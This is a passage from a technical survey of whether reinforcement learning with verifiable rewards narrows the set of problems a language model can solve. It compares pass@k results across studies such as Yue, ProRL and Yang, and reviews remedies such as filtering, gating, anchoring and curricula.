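The assumption that the model uses the same strategy weights for every problem is even stronger. Real models read the question before choosing a strategy. If the model in the example could recognize B's ten problems and use B only on those, pass@1 would rise to 0.70 and no problem would get worse. How much a gain on some problems hurts performance on others therefore depends on how well the model can tell which strategy each problem calls for. The results from Song and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that models do this imperfectly, but neither paper measures how large the shortfall is.

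In Liu's model, training also changes only how often the policy uses each strategy. It doesn't make any strategy work better or add new ones. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot widen what a model can solve depends on this. The planning task described earlier, where training raised both pass@1 and pass@1,024, is hard to explain with Liu's model unless one strategy was close to dominant. Chen and colleagues followed problems that a starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts and found that a noticeable share became solvable during training. A larger number of other problems stopped being solvable as training continued, so the average hid the gains.

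## Whether training reduces the set of problems a model can solve

The dispute over gains and losses like these began in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models at up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts but fewer when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already write, teaches it no fundamentally new reasoning, and narrows the set of problems it can solve. Critics have since questioned whether the models trained long enough, whether the starting models reached correct answers by guessing, and whether the starting models do overtake the trained ones as attempts increase.

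### Starting models that overtake trained ones

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, an open project that ran GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. Each attempt could use up to 16,384 tokens, and the prompts contained no worked examples.

On all six mathematics benchmarks, the starting models overtook the trained models as k increased. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the 32B starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two other trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, began with a lead of nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 but lost it. Programming models and a model for problems with images followed the same pattern.

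Results on individual problems also suggest that training reduces the set of problems a model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about fifty programming problems, another model lost the ability to solve four and gained the ability to solve one after training.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, the curves for the remaining 18 still crossed. They also checked answers to the hardest solved problems by hand and found similar results for both models. The trained model had at least one sound line of reasoning for 23 of 25 GSM8K problems and 4 of 6 AIME problems. The trained model's lower randomness explains only part of the gap. Raising its temperature until its entropy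 matched the starting model's helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind.

Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a competition set, and tested the model as training went on:

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | MATH, pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
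| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Nearly all the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 barely moved. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Liu's model of competing strategies predicts that the gain comes early and most of the loss comes late. But in a comparison of six algorithms, REINFORCE++ avoided the loss, finishing with a slightly higher pass@256 than the starting model on all three sets of problems.

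Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning paths were new by measuring their perplexity under the starting model. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 1.25 corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.8. The trained model's paths had perplexities as low as those of the starting model's own most predictable paths. Yue and colleagues inferred that the starting model could already write the trained model's paths.

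That inference is weak because the test covers only two AIME problems and an average over a long path can hide rare steps. One token with a probability of one in ten thousand raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token path by less than 1%. A path written in familiar language can therefore have low perplexity even if the starting model would almost never produce its key idea.

### Longer training

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), the developers of NVIDIA's ProRL v2 (prolonged reinforcement learning), blame short training runs, which typically last a few hundred steps on one kind of task. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained the first version of ProRL for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000, on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. Every 200 to 500 steps, they replaced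 the reference model in the drift penalty with the current model, so the penalty no longer pulled the model back towards a much older version of itself.

NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that pass@1 and pass@k both rose over thousands of training steps, and that the model solved tasks that the starting model had always failed. It also cites a smaller overlap between the model's phrases and its pre-training data as a sign of innovation, but a model can word a solution differently without using a new method.

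Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested both versions with far more attempts, and four of these researchers had worked on ProRL themselves. They used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem, up to 16,384 on the puzzles, and 1,024 or 2,048 on most other tasks. They then counted the problems that each model solved at least once:

| Trained model | Both models solved | Only the trained model solved | Only the starting model solved |
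|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, 1.5B | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some turnover is luck, because a model that rarely solves a problem may succeed in one batch of attempts and fail in the next. But luck should produce about as many gains as losses. It could easily explain the Phi model's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL v2's 48 gains and 175 losses.

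ProRL still gained a lot on some puzzles. On a hard version of graph colouring, pass@1 rose from 12% to 96%, although both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with the base model's 4%, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% to the base model's 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL v1 kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested, which fits NVIDIA's claim that long training can bring new problems within reach. Over the whole set of tests, however, the number of problems the model lost the ability to solve was more than three times the number it gained.

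Longer training also eventually stops helping. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the ProRL v2 model after its 3,000 steps. Another 535 steps with the usual 16 rollouts per problem took 134 hours and raised its mathematics score only from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 rollouts per problem, the score reached 62.9 after 123 hours and 63.0 after 174. Programming and puzzle scores also rose more with 512 rollouts.

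They blame small groups for missing rare correct options. An option with a 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. In a simulation with one set of options, no correct option lost probability when groups were very large. However, the analysis treats each problem separately, so it leaves out the damage that training on one problem can do to another. The main results are also for single attempts, so they show that more sampling can raise accuracy past a plateau, but not whether the model could again solve the problems it had lost.

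### Counting only sound reasoning

Wen and colleagues agree that the ordinary pass@k curves cross, but argue that much of the starting model's advantage at large k comes from right answers with bad reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@k, also requires sound reasoning. They applied it to DAPO-32B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. DAPO is a version of GRPO that discards groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong.

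An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each path several times. Wen and colleagues reported results for three rules, which accepted a path if one verdict, a majority, or all were favourable. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model stayed well ahead of the starting model at every k. The 2025 set is the better test because its problems appeared after the starting model's training data ended. On MATH and another competition set, AMC 2023, the two models were close because the starting model could already solve the problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found their 9-point gap, training brought no improvement even on the stricter measure. Wen and colleagues think this is because DAPO-32B trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

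Rewarding right answers can improve a model's reasoning because sound reasoning reaches them more often. Suppose half of a model's reasoning paths are sound, and that sound paths reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. The average reward is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.49. With a large group, GRPO gives sound paths an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ +0.61 and flawed paths an average of −0.61. Wen and colleagues prove the general result, assuming only that sound reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. However, a flawed path that happens to reach the right answer still gets +0.82. In their training run, many right answers still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps, even on problems the model almost always got right.

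The theorem does not establish whether training preserves coverage, since a model can shift towards sound reasoning on average while losing its only sound path to some problem. The experiments are more relevant, but they depend on the judge. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found it fairly reliable. However, the judge is a long-reasoning model and may favour the full explanations a trained model writes over the terser work of a starting model. Even if its verdicts are right, the results cover one trained model and show a clear advantage only on two sets of 30 problems.

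### When is a crossover real?

Both sides had assumed that the ordinary curves cross. Yang found that most published comparisons lacked data good enough to show this.

Researchers usually calculate every point on a pass@k curve from the same attempts, so the points are not independent. The estimates of pass@100 and pass@101, for example, are nearly identical. If the test happens to include a few problems that suit the starting model, the whole right-hand side of the curve shifts together, so finding that the trained model scores below the starting model at fifty consecutive values of k may provide little more evidence than finding it at one.

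Separate error bars at each k don't solve this, because a crossover requires the trained model to be ahead at one k and behind at a larger one. Yang calculates the difference between the models on each problem, then repeatedly reweights the problems at random, keeping each problem's weight the same at every k. The variation in the results gives a band that should contain the whole true curve 95% of the time. Yang counts a crossover as confirmed only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

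Token limits are another problem, because starting models often write longer paths than trained ones and so leave more of them unfinished. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a trained model with the same starting model as ProRL, on 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Starting model unfinished (%) | Trained model unfinished (%) | Trained model's lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at the largest k (points) | Crossover confirmed? |
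|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6 | 12.2 | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | No |
| 16k | 15.5 | 1.9 | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | No |
| 32k | 5.6 | 0.4 | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Yes |

More than half of the lead at 8k disappeared once the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers. The tight limit had also hidden the later loss. A tight limit can instead bias the comparison against the trained models. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL hit the limit more often than their starting model and scored below it at every k. At 8,000 tokens, both had higher pass@1 than the starting model and showed no confirmed loss.

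Of nine public trained models, tested at limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, six appeared to fall behind their base models at some k. Only one, the SimpleRL-Zoo version of Qwen2.5-7B, met Yang's test. The upper edge of its band went below zero only from k = 114, and by less than a tenth of a point. It no longer met the test after a correction for testing several models. The other three SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used, including the 32B one, also appeared to fall behind but failed the test.

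The test can miss a real loss. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, Yang estimates that it would detect a loss as small as ProRL's at the 16k limit only 21% of the time. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts, because repeated attempts at one problem don't show how other problems differ. For DeepScaleR at 16k, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each would detect the loss 88% of the time under a strict threshold, while the same total number of attempts spread over 1,000 problems would detect it 49% of the time. Yang's 1,000 problems came from MATH and DeepScaleR's training data, so the test doesn't directly recheck the 9-point gap on Minerva.

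For a better test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and set the limit at 32,768 tokens. Each model made 128 attempts per problem:

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Where the trained model first falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Between k = 12 and 63 |
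| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

Both 1.5B models have a confirmed crossover, so the effect occurs in at least some models. ProRL's long training didn't prevent it. The 7B models started from a stronger model and used different training recipes, so size alone may not explain their better results.

A loss could also appear only after many more attempts. Wu and colleagues used 4,096 or 8,192 attempts on mathematics problems and found that Skywork-OR1-7B lost 34 problems and gained two. Truncation may explain part of the loss, because in Yang's tests this model ran out of tokens more often than its starting model (7.6% of attempts against 2.8%). AceReason-Nemotron-7B lost nine problems and gained five, a difference that could easily be chance.

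### Problems that lock onto one wrong answer

Yang found that training raised the average success rate even on problems that the starting model rarely solved, but success on a small minority of them dropped to zero. Those losses can lower pass@k even if the average success rate stays the same, so a crossover doesn't require every hard problem to become harder. Suppose a starting model solves two problems 1% of the time each, and training moves one to 2% and the other to zero. Pass@256 on the pair falls from 92% to 50%.

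On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed in all 128 attempts on 33 problems (3.1%) that the starting model had solved at least once. Across the models with apparent crossovers that Yang examined, the share was roughly 2% to 3%. The crossovers disappear when these problems are removed. Removing them partly guarantees that result, because at k = 128 the gap between the models is exactly the number of problems gained minus the number lost. Some of the 33 failures must also be due to chance, since a problem with a success rate of 1 in 128 goes unsolved in 128 fresh attempts 37% of the time, even without any training.

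Further sampling gives better evidence that training can make a model lose the ability to solve some problems. In an earlier test with a 16k limit, ProRL had lost 22 problems, and 13 of them remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Over 99% of attempts on the lost problems ended with a complete answer, so the length limit doesn't explain the failures. The most common wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of attempts in the 32k tests and 88% in the 16k test, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the trained models could still solve. In about half of the cases, it was already the starting model's most common mistake.

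Yang also tested whether ProRL could solve nine locked problems when given the beginning of a correct solution written by the starting model. With the first 128 tokens of the solution, it failed all 288 attempts. Even with 4,096 tokens, often nearly the whole solution, it succeeded in only 44 of 256 attempts. On one geometry problem, the trained model identified that certain corner regions overlapped, which was the key to the right answer, but then rejected the correction and gave the same wrong answer in 125 of 128 attempts. A bad first step therefore doesn't fully explain why the trained model fails on these problems.

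### Learning from solutions the model didn't write

In distillation, a model trains on solutions from a stronger model instead of its own. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a version trained by reinforcement learning. The distilled model scored well above the starting model at every k they tested. They concluded that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns, whereas RLVR remains limited by the starting model.

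The experiment shows that a 7B model can solve more problems than it did before, so its size was not the obstacle. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained partly with reinforcement learning, and because the distilled and RLVR models were trained on different data.

Wu and colleagues removed that last difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, DeepMath-103K, once by fine-tuning on its worked solutions and once with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.1%. On four of six benchmarks, DAPO reduced the number of problems the model solved at least once, while fine-tuning did not reduce it on any of the six.

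Yang ran a similar comparison with many more attempts. Yang trained four models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B using GRPO, with 100 updates on 8,000 problems and different group sizes and strengths of the drift penalty. Yang also fine-tuned a fifth model on reference solutions to 1,405 of those problems. All five were then tested on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at each problem and 4,096 new attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

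| Training | First k where it trails the starting model | Lead at k = 4,096 (points) | 95% band (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | Never | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

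At k = 4,096, the GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems out of 3,000 than the base model, and the fine-tuned model solved 24 more. It is suggestive that all four GRPO runs fell behind, but their uncertainty bands at k = 4,096 all include zero. Only the run with eight rollouts had a confirmed crossover, falling behind the base model somewhere between k = 95 and 791. With one attempt, GRPO helped more than fine-tuning, with a gain of about 23 points for the eight-rollout run and about 12 for the fine-tuned model.

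Yang fitted a statistical model to the first 256 attempts, and it predicted that the fine-tuned model would be slightly behind by k = 4,096. This prediction could not replace the direct measurements, because a problem that the language model solves once in a thousand tries and one it solves once in a hundred thousand will both usually show no successes in 256 attempts.

In Yang's runs and those of Wu and colleagues, the fine-tuned models learned from solutions they hadn't written, so both the training method and the source of the solutions changed. These comparisons therefore don't show that fine-tuning protects coverage in general. Zeng and colleagues found that a model can lose coverage when a rejection-sampling loop fine-tunes it on its own solutions. A fairer test of the training method would use the same self-written solutions for GRPO and fine-tuning.

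### Larger models and open problems

For the models tested here, Yue and colleagues are right that RLVR can improve success on a single attempt while making some solvable problems practically unsolvable. The evidence doesn't support their broader claim that the starting model could already produce every reasoning path the trained model uses. Their critics can point out that the losses are small, that the evidence supports no loss in two 7B models, and that some tasks show real gains, such as the planning task Cheng and colleagues used. But they can't claim that longer training prevents the losses, since ProRL, which trained for longer, has one of the two best-established crossovers. The trained models are clearly better for someone who makes only a few attempts per problem.

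Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the confirmed crossovers on Yang's competition set are at the bottom of that range. Yang's controlled runs were also 17 to 30 times shorter than those of DeepScaleR or ProRL. Results from larger-scale training are hard to compare because a benchmark score can rise for different reasons. When reinforcement learning raised MiMo-V2.6's software engineering score, for example, the model may have become more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes complete, started completing tasks it had always failed, or both. Telling these apart would require running the model many times on the same tasks, before and after reinforcement learning.

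Frontier models have also solved open problems in mathematics, so they can do more than repeat published solutions. This doesn't show which stage of training made the difference. Such a model may have learned from pre-training text, from solutions by people or other models, and from reinforcement learning. Its developer may also have given it tools, a proof checker and a huge number of attempts. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the developer would have to test the model from just before that stage on the same problem, with the same tools and number of attempts. If that earlier model failed 10,000 independent attempts and the later one succeeded in one attempt out of ten, reinforcement learning would probably have made each attempt at least 300 times more likely to succeed, even if the earlier model would eventually have solved the problem.

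## Which problems still give a training signal

A model trained with rejection sampling learns nothing from a problem it never solves, and very little from one it always solves, because it already writes the reasoning paths that pass the filter. GRPO gives both kinds of problem zero advantage. With groups of eight rollouts per problem, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong rollouts is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the success rate per attempt. This is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at 0.1 or 0.9, and only 8% at 0.01 or 0.99. According to *Reasoning Arena* (2026), all-wrong groups are common early in training, while the model is weak, and all-right groups become increasingly common later.

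A high score before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a strong signal. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B for different lengths of time before GRPO. As fine-tuning got longer, the best pass@10 that GRPO later reached fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. Versions with a higher pass@1 before GRPO tended to score lower after it. They attribute this to entropy collapse during fine-tuning, since a model that writes nearly the same solution every time rarely produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers.

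### Filtering out uniform groups

A large training set can consist mostly of problems that give no training signal. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tested about 78,000 open mathematics problems and found that only 12.2% gave mixed results. The model never solved 6.3% of the problems and solved the rest in every rollout. At that rate, filling a batch with 512 mixed groups takes about 4,200 groups of rollouts.

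Developers usually respond by filtering the problems. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes the common practice, in which the model attempts each problem several times and developers keep the problems with a middling success rate. DAPO filters during training, after generating the rollouts. GRESO, one of the methods that *ThinkPrior* (2026) surveys, tries to avoid generating rollouts that would be discarded. When a problem's history suggests that its next group will be uniform, GRESO usually skips the problem, but sometimes tries it anyway in case the model has changed.

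In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes its own questions about long documents. The software keeps a question as soon as it has received one right and one wrong answer, and drops it if the first few answers are all right or all wrong. Only 13.1% of Qwen3-8B's questions were kept. The questions it always failed were often faulty, for example because two documents gave conflicting values for the same thing, so more effort on them would often be wasted.

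Filtering out groups in which every answer gets the same reward mostly saves compute and barely changes what GRPO learns. The filter keeps problems that the model solves seven times out of eight, and these matter for coverage.

### Training on problems the model has already solved

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that overtraining is the main cause of lost coverage. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, that already implies a pass@256 near 1. Further updates on the problem can barely extend coverage, but they can still make rare solutions to this and other problems less likely.

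As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), the share of problems it had nearly solved grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues then ran two tests of whether coverage can grow. The first followed 265 problems, from three benchmarks, that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of them at least once in 256 new attempts, but after twenty it solved only 38. By then it also failed 152 of the 711 problems that the starting model had solved.

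Many of these changes could be luck. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed and it has one success across two batches of 256 attempts, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. If it has five, the chance that all five fall in the later batch is only 3%. Among problems with at least five successes in one batch and none in the other, the model had gained 3 by epoch 20 and lost 32. The evidence for losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence for gains.

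In the second test, Yuan, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with a set number of successes in eight rollouts, using zero, one, four and eight in separate runs. Training on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both benchmarks they report. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

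Unlike GRPO, the training used by Yuan, Chen and colleagues could learn from groups in which every rollout was wrong. It used rewards of +1 and −1 and did not cancel them out within a group, so eight wrong rollouts all pushed the model away from what it had written. Suppose a model gives probability 0.90 to one wrong path, 0.08 to another and 0.02 to the right one. Penalizing the more likely wrong path with one gradient step of size 1 on the raw scores raises the right path's probability from 2.0% to 2.2%, although the model has never sampled it. This penalty might also help with the problems where Yang found the model stuck on one wrong answer.

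However, a problem can be solvable even if all eight attempts fail. A problem with a pass@256 of 99% still produces an all-wrong group of eight 87% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making rare successes more common, or from leaving out harmful updates.

### Weighting problems by their room to improve

Bayesian Boundary Gating, which Yuan, Chen and colleagues built on these results, estimates how much each problem can still add to pass@k. It first treats every success rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After m successes in n rollouts, Bayes' rule updates the distribution of p to Beta(m + 1, n − m + 1). The problem's weight is the average, over that distribution, of k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of pass@k with respect to p. For a problem with no successes, the weight is k(n + 1)/(n + k).

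With n = 8 and k = 256, problems with no successes would get 97% of the total weight across the nine possible results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues chose k = 16 for a milder version:

| Successes in eight rollouts | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.00 | 2.09 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0 |

The system keeps sampling until it has 512 problems with a weight above zero, so it saves training computation but may need more rollouts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues combined it with the weighted training introduced by Zhu and colleagues, which gives correct rollouts less weight than wrong ones. The table compares it with weighted training alone and with two simpler remedies:

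| pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Weighted training, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
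| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the first three benchmarks, the gating method preserves coverage but hardly extends it. Its 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. Its pass@1 is 0.9 to 1.8 points lower than that of full weighted training on the first three benchmarks, and 1.9 points lower than that of GRPO on MATH-500. Stopping early recovers much of the lost coverage with no extra work. Each result comes from a single run, and the scoring accepts a path if any of its boxed answers is right, which favours paths that box several.

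### Sampling by past success and model strength

A rejection-sampling loop also trains more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *AdaSTaR*, Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) counted how often STaR trained on each problem in a set of science questions over ten rounds. It used hard problems once or twice and easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance persisted on all six of their datasets. On average, 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

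AdaSTaR records when each problem was last sampled and its success rate. It picks the problems sampled least recently and breaks ties in favour of those with the lowest success rate. On its own, this rule brings in more bad reasoning, because right answers to hard problems are more often reached by luck. Koh and colleagues had GPT-4o check samples of the reasoning used for training, and found that correct answers with flawed reasoning were 9% more common under this rule than under random sampling.

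They therefore limited how many records are updated each round, based on the model's training accuracy. If a round samples m problems and training accuracy is α, the software updates the records of only the first mα² of them. The others stay near the front of the queue. With 1,000 problems and 50% accuracy, 750 stay there, many of them easier problems. At 90% accuracy, only 190 do. The limit thus mixes in easier problems while the model is weak and has less effect as the model improves. All three statistics come from work the loop already does, so tracking them adds almost no computation.

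AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on five of the six benchmarks and tied for first on the sixth, GSM8K. On average, it used 58.6% less training compute than the most accurate other method on each benchmark. The main tests used Llama 3.2 3B, except on GSM8K, where they used Qwen2.5 3B because none of the STaR methods could improve Llama.

| Average accuracy (%) | All six benchmarks | Without CLadder |
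|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| AdaSTaR without the brake | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| AdaSTaR | 77.8 | 74.2 |

Most of the brake's apparent benefit in the first column comes from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 52.4% without it. On the other five benchmarks, favouring hard problems without the brake did only slight harm. AdaSTaR doesn't reduce single-attempt accuracy, but Koh and colleagues didn't measure pass@k, so its effect on coverage is unknown.

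### Anchoring risky problems to the starting model

Per-Problem Base Anchoring treats problems with no observed success almost the opposite way from Bayesian Boundary Gating. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) has the starting model attempt each training problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, the problem gets the ordinary GRPO update. Otherwise, the method ignores the reward and applies a penalty that keeps the model being trained close to the starting model on that problem. The method repeats the test every 100 updates, which adds only about 1% to the number of rollouts. The penalty applies to about 70% of problems at any time.

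The aim is to protect what Zhou calls boundary problems, which the starting model solves on less than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. This means their success rates are between about 0.2% and 10%. At a rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, so training on other problems can erase the solution before GRPO can reinforce it.

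Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH problems, with three runs of each method:

| Omni-MATH test scores (%) | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 | 73.0 |

In a separate diagnostic study with 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the starting model had solved, and anchoring lost 91. But the appendix gives GRPO's total losses across all difficulty levels as only 201. The two figures can't describe the same set of problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is right.

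Anchoring does not lower pass@1 in the main comparison, but the GRPO baseline may be weak. Yue and colleagues reported identical starting scores on their Omni-MATH test and reached a pass@1 of 28.3% with plain GRPO. Their pass@256 fell to 63.9%, so the evidence for anchoring is stronger for coverage than for single attempts. In single runs, a stricter rule requiring two successes in eight attempts lowered pass@1 from 28.8% to 26.1% and raised pass@256 only from 73.2% to 73.6%.

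Choosing the right problems seems to matter. Protecting a random 70% gave 22.4% and 69.7%, and dropping the risky problems from training gave 26.7% and 70.5%. Anchoring still gives up some improvement. Yang found that most problems the starting model solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts became easier after ordinary training, with a median improvement of two to seven times. Anchoring such problems protects the few that would have been lost but gives up direct training on the rest. Zhou also notes that anchoring can only preserve coverage the starting model already has.

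Liu's model of competing strategies suggests that lightly protecting every problem's success rate could lower pass@1 only slightly. Liu considers training that maximizes pass@1 without letting any problem's success rate fall below a fixed fraction of its starting value. If that fraction is one, so that no success rate may fall, the no-free-lunch theorem implies that any gain can be impossible. In the earlier example with strategies A and B, a floor of one tenth would keep B's weight at 0.03. Compared with training without a floor, pass@1 would be 0.585 instead of 0.60, and pass@64 would be about 0.69 instead of 0.60.

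### Moving towards harder problems

A curriculum changes the difficulty of the training problems as the model improves. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) repeatedly estimated the model's success rate on each GSM8K problem from 32 attempts and trained only on problems whose rate fell in a chosen range. Training only on medium-difficulty problems gave a test accuracy of 64.5%. Moving from easy to moderately hard problems gave 65.9%, but continuing to the hardest range lowered it to 64.1%. These are averages over three runs, and the differences are small. The results are consistent with the idea that very hard problems give GRPO too few groups containing both correct and incorrect answers, but the experiment measured accuracy, which is weak evidence about coverage.

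In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to increase coverage directly. They sort problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success, up to 256. In each of three rounds, they pick 10 problems that took more than 32 attempts and 10 that remained unsolved, and fine-tune the model on a teacher's solutions to these 20. They then train the model with GRPO on a range of difficulties chosen to include enough problems that it can sometimes solve. The sorting takes a lot of compute, since each problem can require up to 256 attempts with each of three random seeds.

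Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a starting model had failed a problem in all 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Judging from the totals, the trained models also failed 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

The curriculum raised average pass@1 for all five models, but not always as much as ordinary RLVR did. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's pass@1 was 34.4% after the curriculum and 46.2% after ordinary RLVR. Its pass@256 was also higher after ordinary RLVR (96.4% against 94.8%).

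The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B began at 20.3% on MATH-500, although Zhu and colleagues measured 94.5% on MATH for the smaller Qwen3-4B with thinking switched on. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a model built for long reasoning, began at 15.2%. The answer format, length limits or thinking setting could explain these scores, and the models may have failed some of the "unsolved" problems only because they didn't finish their answers properly.

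Even if the coverage gain is real, the choice of problems may not have caused it, because Cai and colleagues compare their full method, which includes a teacher, with RLVR that had no teacher. The teacher's solutions gave the model successful paths that it hadn't found itself. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) likewise uses a teacher to make problems useful when all of the model's attempts are wrong, instead of filtering them out.

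## Using hints and reference solutions on unsolved problems

A model that fails a problem on every attempt can still produce a correct reasoning path if it gets help. STaR puts the final answer in the prompt. Other methods show the model a full worked solution, the beginning of one, or solved examples of similar problems. Most training sets already include worked solutions, so this help doesn't have to come from a stronger model.

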